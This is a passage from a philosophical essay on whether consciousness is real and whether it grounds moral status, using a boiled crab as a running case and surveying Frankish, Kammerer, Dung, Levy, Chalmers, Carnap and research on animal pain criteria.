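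Schwitzgebel admits that the definition would fail if the things on the first list had nothing important in common. Tomasik doesn't think that is the problem, because he says brain-wide broadcasting already separates the two lists fairly well in people. His main complaint is that the second list may be wrong. Hormone release, for example, may not belong on it, and he doubts that the briefly flashed picture does either. He guesses that the picture produces a small, local signal in the brain, much like the unnoticed feel of a shoe. Schwitzgebel left the shoe example off both lists because researchers disagree about it.

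But Schwitzgebel had allowed for this. If some things on the second list turned out to be conscious, he says, the word might still refer to the feature that the first list has and that people wrongly thought the second list lacked. This is a good answer, and Tomasik agrees that people should revise the lists as they learn more. A realist can then ask what the old list was wrong about. Tomasik would probably say that correcting it is more like clarifying what "furniture" means. Schwitzgebel had given pictures as an example of things that aren't furniture, and Tomasik thought they were furniture because they are movable and decorate a room, though neither had learned anything new about pictures.

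Tomasik also compares consciousness to souls. People who share a religion may agree about which things have souls, but that doesn't mean souls exist. This argument works if they define a soul as an immaterial thing that outlives the body. But if they define it only as the most obvious feature that people have and rocks lack, they might mean having a mind, and then souls would exist. Schwitzgebel defines consciousness in this second way.

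The most serious objection to Schwitzgebel's definition is that nearly all its examples come from human beings. Tomasik imagines training a program to tell deciduous trees from evergreens and then showing it a dandelion. The program might classify the dandelion as deciduous because of its leaves, but nobody should put much trust in that classification. A realist can reply that whether a dandelion keeps its leaves through the winter is a fact about dandelions, however badly the program classifies them. But we know which feature to look for in trees. Schwitzgebel asks readers not to analyse the feature his examples share yet, so Ruth can't learn from his definition what to look for in a crab.

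Tomasik also expects the concept of consciousness to have very blurry edges, and Schwitzgebel grants that it may. Some cases can still be clear. Nobody can say exactly how pale a red has to be before it is pink, but cherry blossom is clearly pink. Likewise, a village that declared that people under torture feel nothing would be wrong, wherever the edge lies. The crab may be a clear case too, or it may be a borderline one, like a reddish pink. If it is borderline, the villagers could call it conscious or not without making a mistake.

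Because the definition assumes so little, realists and their opponents may both be able to accept it. Niikawa argues that illusionists needn't deny that a headache feels like something in the ordinary sense, and concludes that the two sides mostly mean different things by "phenomenal consciousness". Frankish could perhaps accept both of Schwitzgebel's lists and still say that the feature they pick out is only a matter of how brains represent their own states.

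### Joining two brains

The philosopher David Pearce, who helped Vinding with his essay, would like to test whether others are sentient. Reducing Suffering quotes his suggestion that a person could build a reversible bridge between their own thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and the thalamus of another person or a pig. If the pig was in pain, the person would feel it. On HedWeb, Pearce says that until people can do this, or have a truly scientific theory of consciousness, anyone else's sentience is "speculative".

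Something like this bridge already exists between Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins whose brains are connected at the thalamus. According to a speaker in a debate reported by Mind Matters (2025), each can see through the other's eyes. *A case of shared consciousness* concludes that the twins most likely share experiences, not only information, because of where the brain processes what is seen and felt, but that practical tests can't show this directly.

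Tomasik objects that the bridge changes the brains it joins. He imagines wiring a book to someone's head so that its sentences stimulate the parts of the brain that handle language. The person would have the book's words running through their mind, but that wouldn't show that the book was thinking. The wiring and their own brain would have produced the thoughts. If Ruth felt a stab of pain when someone connected her to the crab, the bridge and her own brain might have produced the pain in the same way.

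The philosopher Colin McGinn considers a similar objection to his own version of the test, which Horgan published in *A Modest Proposal for Solving the Solipsism Problem*. In McGinn's version, surgeons would replace Ruth's visual cortex with Owen's. If she could still see, she would know that Owen had been conscious. McGinn concedes that Owen's tissue might have become conscious only when it reached her head. But he thinks it far more plausible that the tissue does the same thing in both places, since her head has nothing special that his lacks.

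This reply is good when both heads are human but much weaker for a crab, because Ruth's brain differs from a crab's in many ways that could matter. It also doesn't help if the bridge only carries signals. Engineers could record what the crab's nerves sent across, wait until the crab was dead, and play the recording to Ruth. If the recording hurt her just as much, her pain would be evidence of what her brain does with such signals, but not of what the crab had felt.

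Another weakness of McGinn's test is that it would miss a perfect zombie, the case on which dualists disagree with everyone else. If Owen's visual cortex produced no experience but passed on exactly the same signals as Ruth's, Ruth would still say and believe that she could see, just as she would still complain of burns if chips replaced her neurons.

Joining the brains with more wires might not help. In the debate that Mind Matters reported, the neuroscientist Christof Koch said that if enough fibres connected two people, both would disappear and a single new mind would take their place. If that happened to Ruth and the pig, the new mind could report only its own feelings, not the pig's. Qualia Computing's *a solution to the problem of other minds* (2015) tries to get round this with a puzzle that is supposed to be solvable only by a conscious being, such as arranging colours so that the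 distances between them match how different they look. The other creature would receive the puzzle while the brains were joined, solve it alone, and rejoin so that its partner could check the answer. But a program with good data on human colour vision could produce much the same arrangement without seeing anything.

*Quining Qualia* (Dennett 1988) raises an older doubt. Dennett imagines a cable that feeds one person's visual experience into another's brain. The second person reports a yellow sky and red grass, so the technician turns the plug over, and the second person then reports a blue sky. The engineers can decide which way up the plug should go only by making the two people's reports match, and they had those reports before they built the cable. Dennett was asking whether colours look the same to different people. The crab is a harder case because it gives no reports to match.

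So Tomasik's reply is strongest here. Joining brains could make people more confident about one another, but it probably couldn't settle whether a crab feels anything. That question could still have an answer, even if nobody can find it. Nobody can now find out how many crabs were alive on the day Columbus reached the Bahamas, but there was a particular number. Block makes a similar point about his android. An eliminativist therefore needs another reason to call the question about the crab empty.

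### Getting it wrong

If there is a fact about whether the crab is conscious, Owen has a reason to pay the clairvoyant even though he knows all about the crab's nerves. She would be telling him something about the two minutes in the pot that he couldn't get from a dictionary. It also makes sense for him to put the chance that the crab is conscious at 5%, and to change that number when he learns something relevant.

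Evidence can bear on which systems suffer without settling which ones to care about. In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding notes that people with certain mutations in the SCN9A gene can't feel physical pain, which suggests that pain depends on rather specific machinery. He infers that very simple systems probably don't suffer. As an analogy, he asks whether we have any reason to think that an electron wants to go to a Taylor Swift concert to share it on Instagram. Tomasik could accept every fact about the gene and still give electrons a little weight. He treats their difference from us as a reason to care less about them, while Vinding treats it as evidence that they have no suffering to care about.

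Realists disagree about which systems are conscious, and the stakes can be high. In *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*, Vinding (2021) interviewed Pearce, who thinks digital computers are not subjects of experience. Pearce argues that even if every 1 and 0 in a computer were a tiny speck of experience, running a program wouldn't join them into one mind that could see a whole football match. He has a tentative theory of how brains manage this, based on quantum physics, and says an experiment could refute it. If Pearce is right about computers, anyone who spends their life protecting programs from torment is helping nobody, but if he is wrong, people who follow him could ignore an enormous amount of suffering. Vinding warns that this sort of error could make efforts to reduce suffering "catastrophically misconceived".

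Owen could make the same kind of error with one crab. He might study its nerves for years, decide in good conscience that it feels nothing, and boil it alive. If it does feel, the crab is in pain for two minutes, even if nobody could ever have shown him that he was wrong.

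## Whether consciousness keeps its moral importance if eliminativism is true

Suppose now that the eliminativist is right, and that Ruth's burn never had the felt hurt she believes in. A sentientist who accepts this seems to face an alarming argument:

1. A being matters morally for its own sake only if it is phenomenally conscious.
2. Nothing is phenomenally conscious.
3. So nothing matters morally for its own sake.

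If this is right, Owen doesn't wrong the crab by boiling it, and he wouldn't wrong Ruth by boiling her. The philosopher Galen Strawson, whom Frankish quotes, thinks that if there are no phenomenal properties, there is no suffering, and "no one has ever really caused anyone any pain".

Few people could believe this for long, and a realist can treat its absurdity as a reason to reject line 2. An eliminativist can reply that "phenomenally conscious" means different things in lines 1 and 2. On this view, pain and joy are real and matter, and accepting line 2 means rejecting only a philosopher's description of them. Or an eliminativist can reject line 1 and say that people and crabs mattered all along for some other reason.

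Tomasik avoids the argument more simply, because he defined "conscious emotion" as the physical operations he cares about, and those exist whether or not qualia do. But anyone who thinks people can be wrong about what matters will want a better reason to care about those operations than the fact that Tomasik does.

### The same pain under a better description

In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) argues that pain is real and matters as much as people thought, and he calls illusionism "good news". He says that if someone punched him on the nose, he would enter a state he disliked very much, and that this state is an example of what he means by pain. Realists can point to the same state but disagree with him about what it is an example of. The Greeks disagreed about epilepsy in the same way, since Hippocrates denied that it was a divine affliction but not that people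 had seizures.

Frankish then has to explain why a punch on the nose is bad. He answers that pain seizes a person's attention, disrupts their thoughts, gives them a powerful sense that something is harming their body, and makes them desperate for relief. It leaves them restless, helpless and afraid. He thinks that pain is bad because of these reactions, and that there is no further feel behind them.

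An illusionist account of pain can seem to leave out the worst part, which is how pain feels. François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, illustrates this with the case of Piotr, who wakes every night in excruciating pain. For an hour he can't move or speak. Then he falls asleep again, and in the morning he remembers nothing and behaves as usual. Zombie Piotr goes through the same physical hour without feeling anything. Kammerer accepts that Zombie Piotr's nights are bad too, but thinks it would be an "amazing coincidence" if they were exactly as bad as Piotr's, since Piotr also feels the pain. If everyone is in Zombie Piotr's position, illusionists may have to revise their view of how bad pain is.

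In reply, Frankish asks what people do when they imagine Piotr's nights. He recalls the worst pain he has ever had, supposes that Piotr's is like that or worse, and adds the thought that it has an irreducibly subjective feel. But if illusionism is true, the pain he recalled had no such feel and was the same sort of state as Zombie Piotr's. Zombie Piotr seems better off only because people imagine his nights differently, by thinking of a few abstract items such as "desires" and "judgments" instead of recalling a pain.

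Frankish is working out what follows from illusionism. If he were arguing for it, a realist could fairly object that the pain he recalled did have a feel.

Frankish also reverses the case. Suppose Piotr has the feel of pain but none of the reactions. He isn't tense, his heart isn't racing, and he can think about whatever he likes. He doesn't want relief, and he doesn't even believe he is in pain. Frankish doubts he can imagine this, but he certainly doesn't find it worse than having all the reactions and no feel. This argument is harder for realists to dismiss. A dualist, who thinks the feel and the reactions are separate, must either say that Piotr's calm nights are terrible or admit that the reactions account for much of what makes pain bad.

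Frankish's good news is mainly about animals. He argues that if moral status depended on irreducibly subjective feels, nobody could check which creatures had them. He compares this to an economics that located value in an inscrutable essence only loosely connected to prices. An illusionist can study what a creature is sensitive to and how it reacts, and use this to place it in what Frankish calls "consciousness space". People could then ask how they should care about the creature, instead of whether they should. The crab wouldn't need to be under the illusion of phenomenal consciousness to have moral status. On his view, the ability to introspect only adds further reactions, such as worrying about what a pain means for one's health.

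He also says that realists must divide creatures sharply into those with a subjective life and those without one. That may be true of people who believe in irreducibly subjective feels, but Schwitzgebel's more modest realism allows for borderline cases. Frankish's good news would help someone who knew less about crabs, but it doesn't help Ruth and Owen. They already know how the crab reacts to everything, and Frankish concedes that people can't learn from any theory of consciousness how much weight to give another creature's suffering.

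### Kammerer's argument against sentience

Two years earlier, Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, had drawn a less comforting conclusion. His target is the idea that sentience is a "magic bullet", a single property that sets the creatures who have it far above those who don't. People draw a similar contrast between mental states. They worry a great deal about pain during surgery, but hardly at all about whatever state in an anaesthetised patient's brain comes closest to pain. Kammerer thinks that sentience probably can't justify such contrasts. His argument goes roughly like this:

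1. Minds consist entirely of ordinary material processes.
2. When people introspect, phenomenal consciousness doesn't seem to be anything of the kind.
3. So either it doesn't exist, or it exists but isn't what it seems to be.
4. If it doesn't exist, it can't make anything matter.
5. If it isn't what it seems, there is often no fact about whether another creature has it, and moral status can't depend on something so unsettled.
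6. If it isn't what it seems, people also lose their main reason for thinking that it has special value.
7. So phenomenal consciousness probably has no special value.

Kammerer assumes premise 1 and invites anyone who rejects it to treat the rest as a "what if". Frankish wouldn't be troubled by premise 4, since he thinks the states people call pains are real whatever they turn out to be. But Kammerer says premises 5 and 6 apply to those states too.

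Premise 5 is the argument from indeterminacy, which Kammerer bases on the work of Papineau, Carruthers and Birch. If it succeeds, people must sometimes decide whether to call a crab's states conscious, and Owen's duties to the crab would depend on a partly arbitrary decision. Kammerer finds that unacceptable, but he admits that people who don't believe in moral facts might tolerate it. The philosopher Brian Cutter uses similar considerations to argue against reductive materialism.

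Premise 6 is the argument from justification, which Kammerer thinks may be the more serious. People ordinarily believe they can tell that pain is bad just by attending to it, without moral theory. Few other moral beliefs seem so secure. Most ancient Greeks apparently saw nothing wrong with slavery, and Kant thought masturbation was very wrong, so people can be confident in a moral belief and still be mistaken. The belief that pain is bad seemed safe from this sort of error because attending to pain seemed to reveal fully what it is. But if people are badly wrong about what their pain is, Kammerer argues, they should be less sure of what else they seem to learn by attending to it.

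He compares this to learning that "God" refers to the whole of nature, or to aliens running the universe as a simulation. A believer who had obeyed God because God was perfectly good would need a new reason to obey the aliens. Similarly, if neuroscientists discovered that all conscious states share a process F, which every animal definitely has or definitely lacks, Premise 5 would no longer apply, but people would still have to ask why F should matter.

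The argument from justification removes a reason for thinking that pain has special value, but it doesn't show that pain is harmless, and other reasons might replace the one it removes. Still, Kammerer disagrees with Carruthers, who thought that anyone who already felt obliged to protect animals could carry on as before. If Ruth stuns crabs because she knows how bad her own burns felt, she can't stop trusting that knowledge and expect her reason for stunning crabs to stay as strong.

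### The exchange with Dung

Dung rejects both premises in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*. He thinks the argument from indeterminacy works only against type-B materialists, who have no description of consciousness accurate enough to fix what the word refers to. Type-A materialists may have one. It might include the beliefs that a creature that reports an object is usually conscious of it, that a look-up table isn't conscious, and that having a brain as complex as a person's is normally enough for consciousness. Dung suggests beliefs like these could make the word refer to a single property, as happened with "water" and H2O.

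Some borderline cases would remain, but Dung expects them to be rare, and he points out that morality has borderline cases anyway. Someone might have a duty to give $10 a month to charity but not a million, even though there is no exact cent at which the duty ends.

On justification, Dung says that people can reliably tell by introspection that they are in pain or seeing a red tomato, but go wrong when they take these experiences to be non-physical. A judgment like "whatever this is, it's really bad" is neutral about what pain is made of, so he sees no reason to give it up when we give up the belief that pain is non-physical.

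Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, finds three flaws in this argument. One is that Dung defends only the claim that consciousness sometimes contributes to value, while Kammerer was attacking the stronger claim that conscious states matter in a way that their nearest unconscious counterparts don't. By analogy, he says, men have rights, but that doesn't mean they have rights that women lack. If Dung is right only about the weaker claim, Ruth learns very little about whether a conscious crab matters more than an unconscious one.

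Another flaw is that the beliefs on Dung's list don't pick out a single property. Kammerer imagines meeting identical twins who both introduce themselves as Bob. He thinks of Bob as one man, but that doesn't make "Bob" the name of just one of the twins. People's intuitions about consciousness also conflict. Many think that the population of China as a whole wouldn't be conscious if its members passed messages in the pattern of a brain's neurons, which suggests that consciousness depends on biology. Many also think that a person would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced their neurons with silicon chips that did the same job, which suggests that consciousness doesn't depend on biology.

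The remaining flaw concerns introspection. Kammerer says that exceptionally high trust is easy to damage. A single mistake in the Bible undermines the belief that it is infallible, but not the belief that it contains grains of historical truth. The badness of pain seemed so certain partly because people seemed to know their pains directly, and he thinks they are wrong about that. He adds that when people judge conscious pain to be bad in a special way, they credit it with an extraordinary property, just as they do when they judge it to be non-physical. He expects critics to keep proposing other ways to sort the good judgments from the bad.

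Kammerer has the stronger argument about indeterminacy, because Ruth and Owen could accept every belief on Dung's list and still disagree about the crab. But this helps him only against people who think that moral status must be settled in nearly every case, and Tomasik, for example, doesn't think so. On justification, Kammerer himself says it is still an open question how much confidence people should lose.

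A simpler problem is that introspection alone can't show that conscious pain is far worse than its nearest unconscious counterpart. Ruth can introspect her burn and judge that it is bad, but she can't introspect an unconscious state to compare it with. People believe conscious pain is far worse because of cases like the anaesthetised patient, who also differs from a waking one in other ways, such as having no desire for the surgeon to stop.

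### Crushed hopes

Dennett asked why a zombie's crushed hopes should matter less than a conscious person's. A zombie might spend ten years on a novel that every publisher rejects, then stop writing, sleep badly and avoid its friends. Someone who thinks none of this matters has to explain what conscious experience would have added. The question is more pressing for an eliminativist, who thinks human novelists lack conscious experience too.

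Levy (2024) argues in *Consciousness Ain't All That* that access consciousness can account for most of the moral importance that philosophers attribute to phenomenal consciousness, though he doesn't assume illusionism. Some philosophers say that patients deserve respect because nobody else can have their experiences. Levy replies that when he is thinking about giraffes, nobody else knows unless he tells them, whether or not the thought feels like anything. Others say that people are responsible for a remark only if they experience themselves as endorsing it. Levy imagines Donald, whose phenomenal consciousness comes and goes while the rest of his mind works normally. If Donald makes eight racist remarks, it would be odd to excuse three of them because he lacked phenomenal consciousness when he made them.

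Levy also considers the main theories of what makes a life go well. If a good life consists of things like friendship and achievement, a zombie seems able to have most of them. If it consists of getting what one wants, a zombie can often get that too. The philosopher Charles Siewert objects that he wants to feel the sun on his cheeks, and his zombie twin never will. Levy answers that a person can still matter despite having some hopeless desires, such as his own desire to play football for Arsenal. Zombies do worst if a good life consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, though some philosophers think even pleasure doesn't depend on how things feel.

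A thought experiment that Uriah Kriegel adapted from Siewert supports the other side. God offers to fulfil all your desires, including one for a book that transforms philosophy, on condition that you lose all phenomenal consciousness. Kriegel thinks this would be no better for him than dying and having a duplicate take his place. Levy isn't sure he shares the intuition, and he doubts everyone in history would have. The Greeks of Homer's time prized glory above life and might have accepted God's offer for their own sakes.

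He thinks sentientists have trouble with mice as well. If phenomenal consciousness gave every creature that had it a dignity that nobody may trade away, it would be wrong to set mousetraps to protect a grain store, even if many human lives depended on the grain. Sentientists could say that richer experience counts for more, but nobody knows that human experience is the richest. Mantis shrimps, for example, have at least 12 kinds of light-sensitive cell, while people have three kinds for colour.

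Levy concludes that phenomenal consciousness may contribute a good deal to some of what people value, but is probably not the only source of moral status and may not be the main one. That would leave an eliminativist with most of ethics intact. But Levy says that pain, unlike most of his experiences, does seem to him to be bad largely because of how it feels. His argument is therefore much stronger for novelists than for the crab in hot water, where pain is the only known concern.

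Shepherd (2024) discusses a similar case in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, on which Kriegel and Shelly Kagan disagree. A scientist is about to cut open a small robot to see how it works when another robot, its mother, runs up and begs for its life. The robots have plans and ambitions but no experiences. Kagan has no doubt that it would be wrong to go on. Kriegel says that one would have to be "seriously confused" to think that this harms a collection of metal plates. If eliminativism is true, Kriegel can't say that a human child differs from the robot by having phenomenal consciousness. He would have to find some other difference, or agree with Kagan.

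### Vulcans

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers considers creatures who are conscious but never feel good or bad. He calls them philosophical Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They see, think and act consciously. They may work hard to advance science or help their families because they judge these things important, but they feel no pleasure when they succeed and aren't hurt when they fail.

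Vulcans are conscious but feel no joy or sorrow. According to sentientists who follow Singer, a driver who killed a Vulcan to save an hour would do the Vulcan no wrong. Chalmers thinks the killing would be monstrous, and about as bad as killing a human. He also thinks it would be appalling to say that people with very slight joys and sorrows matter much less than everyone else. But if these people matter fully, he finds it hard to see how the small difference between having slight feelings and having none could matter so much morally.

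The philosopher Declan Smithies defended the opposite view in 2025. He thinks that a Vulcan may matter in the way a forest does, but not for its own sake. He also describes a blob on the ocean floor whose only experiences are occasional ones of brightness. Nothing can go well or badly for the blob, so he concludes that consciousness alone isn't enough for moral status. Chalmers is unsure about the blob but more confident that conscious thought is enough.

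He is less sure about zombies than about Vulcans. He would save one conscious human over one zombie, and probably over five. He has no clear intuition about choosing between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, though in practice he would sacrifice the chicken in case zombies matter. He tentatively explains this by suggesting that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, so friendship or success has no value for anyone who isn't conscious.

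Shepherd thinks that sympathy for Vulcans should lead people to care about more beings than Chalmers wants to include. If Vulcans matter because they have goals and know what is worth pursuing, zombies seem to have goals and knowledge too. One might object that zombies are deluded, because they claim to have feelings that they lack. So Shepherd imagines zombie Vulcans, who make no such claim and ask others only to respect their plans. He can't find a good reason to empathize with a Vulcan but not with a zombie Vulcan.

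If eliminativism is true, a Vulcan is no different from its zombie twin, but it still differs from a person because it has none of the reactions that Frankish thinks make pain bad. An eliminativist therefore has to decide whether plans matter in a being without those reactions, and whether the reactions matter in a being without plans. The second question applies to the crab, which struggles in hot water but probably has no plans. Someone who agrees with Kagan about the robots because the robots have hopes for their own lives could object to harming Vulcans but not to boiling the crab.

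Chalmers thinks the question may soon become practical, because engineers have standard ways to build something like perception and reasoning into AI systems but no agreed way to build in anything like pleasure or pain.

### Wanting to get out of the pot

Kammerer suggests that ethics could start from desires instead of feelings. The crab's two minutes in the pot would then be bad because the crab wants to get out and can't. This view fits some unusual cases well. Dung mentions people with pain asymbolia, who may feel pain without finding it bad. If they don't want the pain to stop, it is hard to say how stopping it would help them.

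Kammerer thinks neither of his arguments applies to desire. People can define desire by what it does, without relying on introspection, so there should be a fact about whether a crab has it. And if the definition doesn't mention feels, people's reasons for valuing desires don't depend on a mistaken picture of feels.

But "desire" may be no more definite than "conscious". Dung points out that preferences are physical states too, and so also have borderline cases. Suppose Ruth and Owen argue about whether the crab wants to leave the pot. If wanting is just having a state that drives a creature away from something, the crab wants to leave, and a bacterium that swims away from acid has wants too. If wanting means giving up one good thing to avoid something worse, the crab that abandoned its shelter qualifies and the bacterium may not. If wanting requires thinking about the future, perhaps neither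 qualifies.

Kammerer can accept all of this, because he doesn't want to replace consciousness with another single test of which systems matter. He describes a scale of desires that runs from the crudest, which even bacteria may have, to a person's wish to go on caring about something they love. He thinks the more sophisticated desires matter more, and that people should refine the scale as they learn more about other minds. That seems sensible, but a sentientist could treat consciousness the same way, by listing functions such as access and self-monitoring and giving each some weight. If a graded list is good enough for desire, indeterminacy isn't much of an objection to using consciousness, and Kammerer has to rely on the argument from justification.

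That argument may threaten desires too. Many people think a frustrated desire is bad partly because frustration feels bad, and Kammerer has asked them to leave the feeling out. Warren Quinn imagined a man with a brute urge to turn on radios. The man doesn't want to hear the news or the music, and he gets no pleasure from turning the radios on. Smithies says the urge gives him no reason to do it. Chalmers thinks it gives him some reason, though not a very good one, and that Vulcans are different because they judge their goals to be important.

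The crab doesn't judge anything to be important, but its urge to escape isn't idle like the radio man's, because signals from its injuries override everything else it is trying to do. If Owen asks why that should matter, Ruth can't reply that the crab has the felt hurt she used to believe in. But she can ask him why he pulls his own hand out of hot water, since an eliminativist would say that he isn't escaping that kind of hurt either.

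## Which questions about consciousness remain useful for decisions

Ruth and Owen know everything about their crab's nerves, but people who make decisions about crabs rarely know that much. Suppose Nadia advises a restaurant chain that is considering buying machines to stun crabs before cooks boil them. She has money for some research and wants to spend it on questions whose answers will help her decide.

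The arguments about definitional questions suggest that a question is pragmatically acceptable if it meets two conditions. At least one possible answer would change what Nadia ought to recommend, and she can ask the question without the word "conscious" or its synonyms. Tomasik doesn't state this test himself. The first condition comes from the value of information, and the second from the advice of Yudkowsky and Chalmers to ban a disputed word and see what is left.

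Nadia could ask how many hairs a crab has on its left claw without mentioning consciousness, but the answer wouldn't affect the decision about the stunners. The answer to "Is the crab really conscious?" might well affect it, especially if she is a sentientist, but she can't ask that question once she has given up the word "conscious" and its synonyms.

Whether a question is useful also depends on what the person asking it already knows. Nadia would learn something useful by finding out whether signals from a crab's injuries reach its brain, but Ruth and Owen already know the answer.

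### Carnap on choosing a way of speaking

The idea that some questions about what exists are really choices about language goes back at least to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), he wanted to reassure scientists who used words like "number" and "property" but worried that this committed them to strange abstract objects. He distinguished two types of question. People ask internal questions within a way of speaking they already accept, and they use its rules to look for the answer. For example, they can look at a desk to see if there is a white piece of paper on it, or prove that there is a prime number above a hundred. External questions are about whether a whole system of things is real, such as whether there are really any numbers. Carnap thought that philosophers had never managed to explain what they meant by external questions.

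Carnap thought we could sensibly ask whether to adopt a way of speaking. This is a practical decision, so it can't be true or false, only more or less useful for some purpose. Facts can still guide the decision. Physicists describe a position in space with three coordinates because ordinary observation makes this convenient. If someone confirmed beyond doubt that a ball had moved out of a sealed box at a séance, he says, it might be advisable to use four.

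Carnap suspected that a philosophical dispute was a pseudo-question until both sides could name possible evidence that they would both count as relevant. Ruth and Owen can't do this, since they expect the same result from every experiment. Carnap had long been suspicious of such disputes, and the essay cites his 1928 book on pseudo-problems in philosophy, whose subtitle mentions other minds.

But the question about the crab isn't clearly external. Ruth and Owen already talk about pain and have ways of telling when the other is in it, so a realist can say that theirs is an ordinary internal question that nobody has answered yet. An eliminativist would reply that the rules for using "pain" stop applying somewhere between Owen and the crab. People then have to extend the rules, which is a practical decision much like the one Putnam described for his robot Oscar.

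Carnap was mainly interested in languages for science and semantics, where people largely agree about what they want a language to do. But a seafood company might find it convenient to use a language in which crabs don't count as able to suffer. Nadia therefore has to decide what she wants to protect before she can judge which way of speaking is useful.

W.V. Quine rejected Carnap's distinction because he saw no sharp boundary between questions of meaning and questions of fact, or between accepting a language and accepting a claim made in it. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, says the distinction is now widely regarded as refuted, largely because of Quine, but argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's main points untouched. If Quine is right, some of Nadia's questions will be partly about crabs and partly about words, but she can still cross out "conscious" and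 see how much of each question remains.

### Five kinds of question

The table applies the two conditions to questions that people ask about crabs and consciousness.

| Kind | Example | Could an answer change a decision? | Can people ask it without the disputed words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Will a crab put up with a shock to keep a good shell? | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological | Why do people think a full description of their brain leaves something out? | Yes, if they rely on that thought when judging animals | Yes |
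| Linguistic | What do English speakers mean by "conscious"? | Rarely, except where a law or a promise uses the word | Yes, because it is about the word itself |
| Moral | How much should it count that a crab's injury signals override everything else it is doing? | Yes | Yes |
| Bare | But is the crab *really* conscious? | Yes, for a sentientist | No |

People often phrase the factual question as whether an animal trades off pain against reward. Nadia has to give up the word "pain", but she can still ask whether a hermit crab weighs an electric shock against its need for a shell. In experiments, crabs that received the same shock were more likely to abandon their shell if it was of a kind they liked less. This suggests that the crab does weigh the two, and that leaving isn't a simple reflex. If Nadia cares about whether injury competes with an animal's other needs, this result is relevant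 to her.

Psychological questions are useful because people rely on their intuitions about animals, and some intuitions have poor sources. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, describes watching a video of a crab tearing off its own claw. The crab looked nonchalant to him, and he first thought it couldn't be conscious, or it would be writhing in agony. Then he reflected that this might be what a crab in agony looks like. He also warns that people may be readier to care about something with a roughly human face, though few would defend that as a reason. If Nadia discovered that her indifference to crabs came mainly from their faces, she should trust it less. Similarly, an explanation of why people believe in qualia could matter to someone who dismisses all the evidence about crabs because it leaves out how experience feels.

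The linguistic question meets the second condition because Nadia can point to the word "conscious" on a page and ask how people use it. She would need the answer if the chain had promised its customers never to boil a conscious animal alive. Otherwise a survey of English speakers wouldn't help her.

Ruth and Owen have no use for the factual questions, but they can still ask the moral question of how much a crab's injury signals should count against the price of a stunner. Nadia has to ask it too, because no experiment will answer it.

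The bare question fails only the second condition. As with Chalmers's bedrock concepts, this failure doesn't show that the question is empty.

### Fourteen criteria out of seventeen

Nadia could start with *Defining and assessing animal pain* (Sneddon, Elwood and colleagues, 2014), the review whose table Tomasik criticised. The review uses two criteria for pain. First, an animal should respond differently to harmful events and harmless ones, for example by protecting itself and learning to avoid the harm. Second, the harmful event should change the animal's motivation, so that it makes different choices afterwards.

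They divide these requirements into 17 criteria and list which groups of animals meet each one. *Defining pain and painful sentience in animals* (Walters 2018) reprints a version of the list in which decapods, the group that includes crabs, meet 14. They have nociceptors, which are nerve cells that detect damage. They guard wounds, give something up to avoid harm, and balance avoiding it against other needs. The three they don't meet are giving themselves painkillers, giving something up to get painkillers, and learning that a signal means relief is coming. Insects meet eight, including the one about relief.

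In these scores, a group meets a criterion if at least one of its species does, so a result from hermit crabs may not hold for the crabs in Nadia's kitchens. If a group isn't listed as meeting a criterion, that may only be because nobody has done the experiment.

Sneddon and colleagues treat the criteria as evidence of an experience. They say the criteria can show beyond a reasonable doubt whether a species experiences pain. Walters is more cautious but also looks for several kinds of evidence of a state that nobody can measure directly. On this reading, each criterion that crabs meet should make Nadia more confident that boiling hurts them.

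How much more confident she should become depends on the criterion. Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 100 that crabs feel pain, and each criterion they meet doubles the odds. Meeting fourteen criteria would multiply the odds by 16,384, to about 164 to 1. But this would count some facts several times. An animal whose nociceptors send signals to its brain will almost certainly process those signals there, so the three criteria about nociceptors, pathways and central processing are hardly independent evidence. Walters adds that central processing occurs in even the simplest animals anyone has examined, so by itself it is probably weak evidence of conscious pain. He gives more weight to experiments on what an animal will choose, learn or give up.

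Other researchers examine individual criteria more closely. Brown and Birch, in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, argue that the strength of this evidence depends on the kind of trade-off and the neural machinery that produces it. *Detecting animal pain* uses the roundworm *C. elegans* as a contrast case to argue that behavioural signs of pain are much less reliable than scientists usually suggest.

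Tomasik reads the same list as a partial description of what "pain" means. He takes "14 out of 17" as a measure of how much of a familiar cluster of abilities crabs have, not as a step towards a probability that they feel pain. If crabs turned out never to give themselves painkillers, Sneddon and colleagues might lower their confidence that crabs feel pain, whereas Tomasik would say that crabs have slightly less of what people call pain. The roundworm isn't a problem for his reading either, because he can say that it has a little of the cluster and ask how much that matters.

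The two readings can also rank the criteria differently. Receptors for painkilling drugs are useful evidence that an animal's nervous system has something in common with ours. But if Nadia is choosing which processes to care about, she is unlikely to care about a receptor for its own sake. She might care a great deal about an animal that gives up food to escape, since giving up food is evidence of how badly it wants to get away.

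In practice the readings are closer than they sound, because Tomasik concedes in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that behaviour is evidence about hidden processing in the brain. So Nadia can reasonably treat a guarded leg as a clue to something she hasn't observed. Tomasik would add that someone with enough time and computing power could find out everything the clue points to. A realist may think that person would still be guessing about how it feels.

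Nadia can commission the same experiments whichever reading she prefers. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), Birch and his colleagues applied eight criteria to evidence from more than 300 scientific publications. They also examined how commercial practices might affect the animals' welfare, which is the sort of information Nadia needs. An eliminativist could use most of what they found, even though they were asking about sentience.

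### A forecast of what one would care about

Muehlhauser wrote his report to help Open Philanthropy decide which kinds of animals its grants should aim to benefit. He expected consciousness to have fuzzy boundaries, and in one heading he asks which "consciousness-related processes" he morally cares about. He doesn't think there are objective moral facts, and he treats a moral judgment as a forecast of what he would value if he knew more and had longer to consider the arguments, rather than as a report of how he feels today.

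In the most demanding version of this method, he imagines a large population of copies of himself who learn many facts, hear many arguments and then advise him. He also tries to predict what he will think about a case in two months, because he can check that prediction. He gives less weight to reactions with a suspicious source, such as instinctive disgust at spiders. He says he used only a small part of this method for the judgments in his report.

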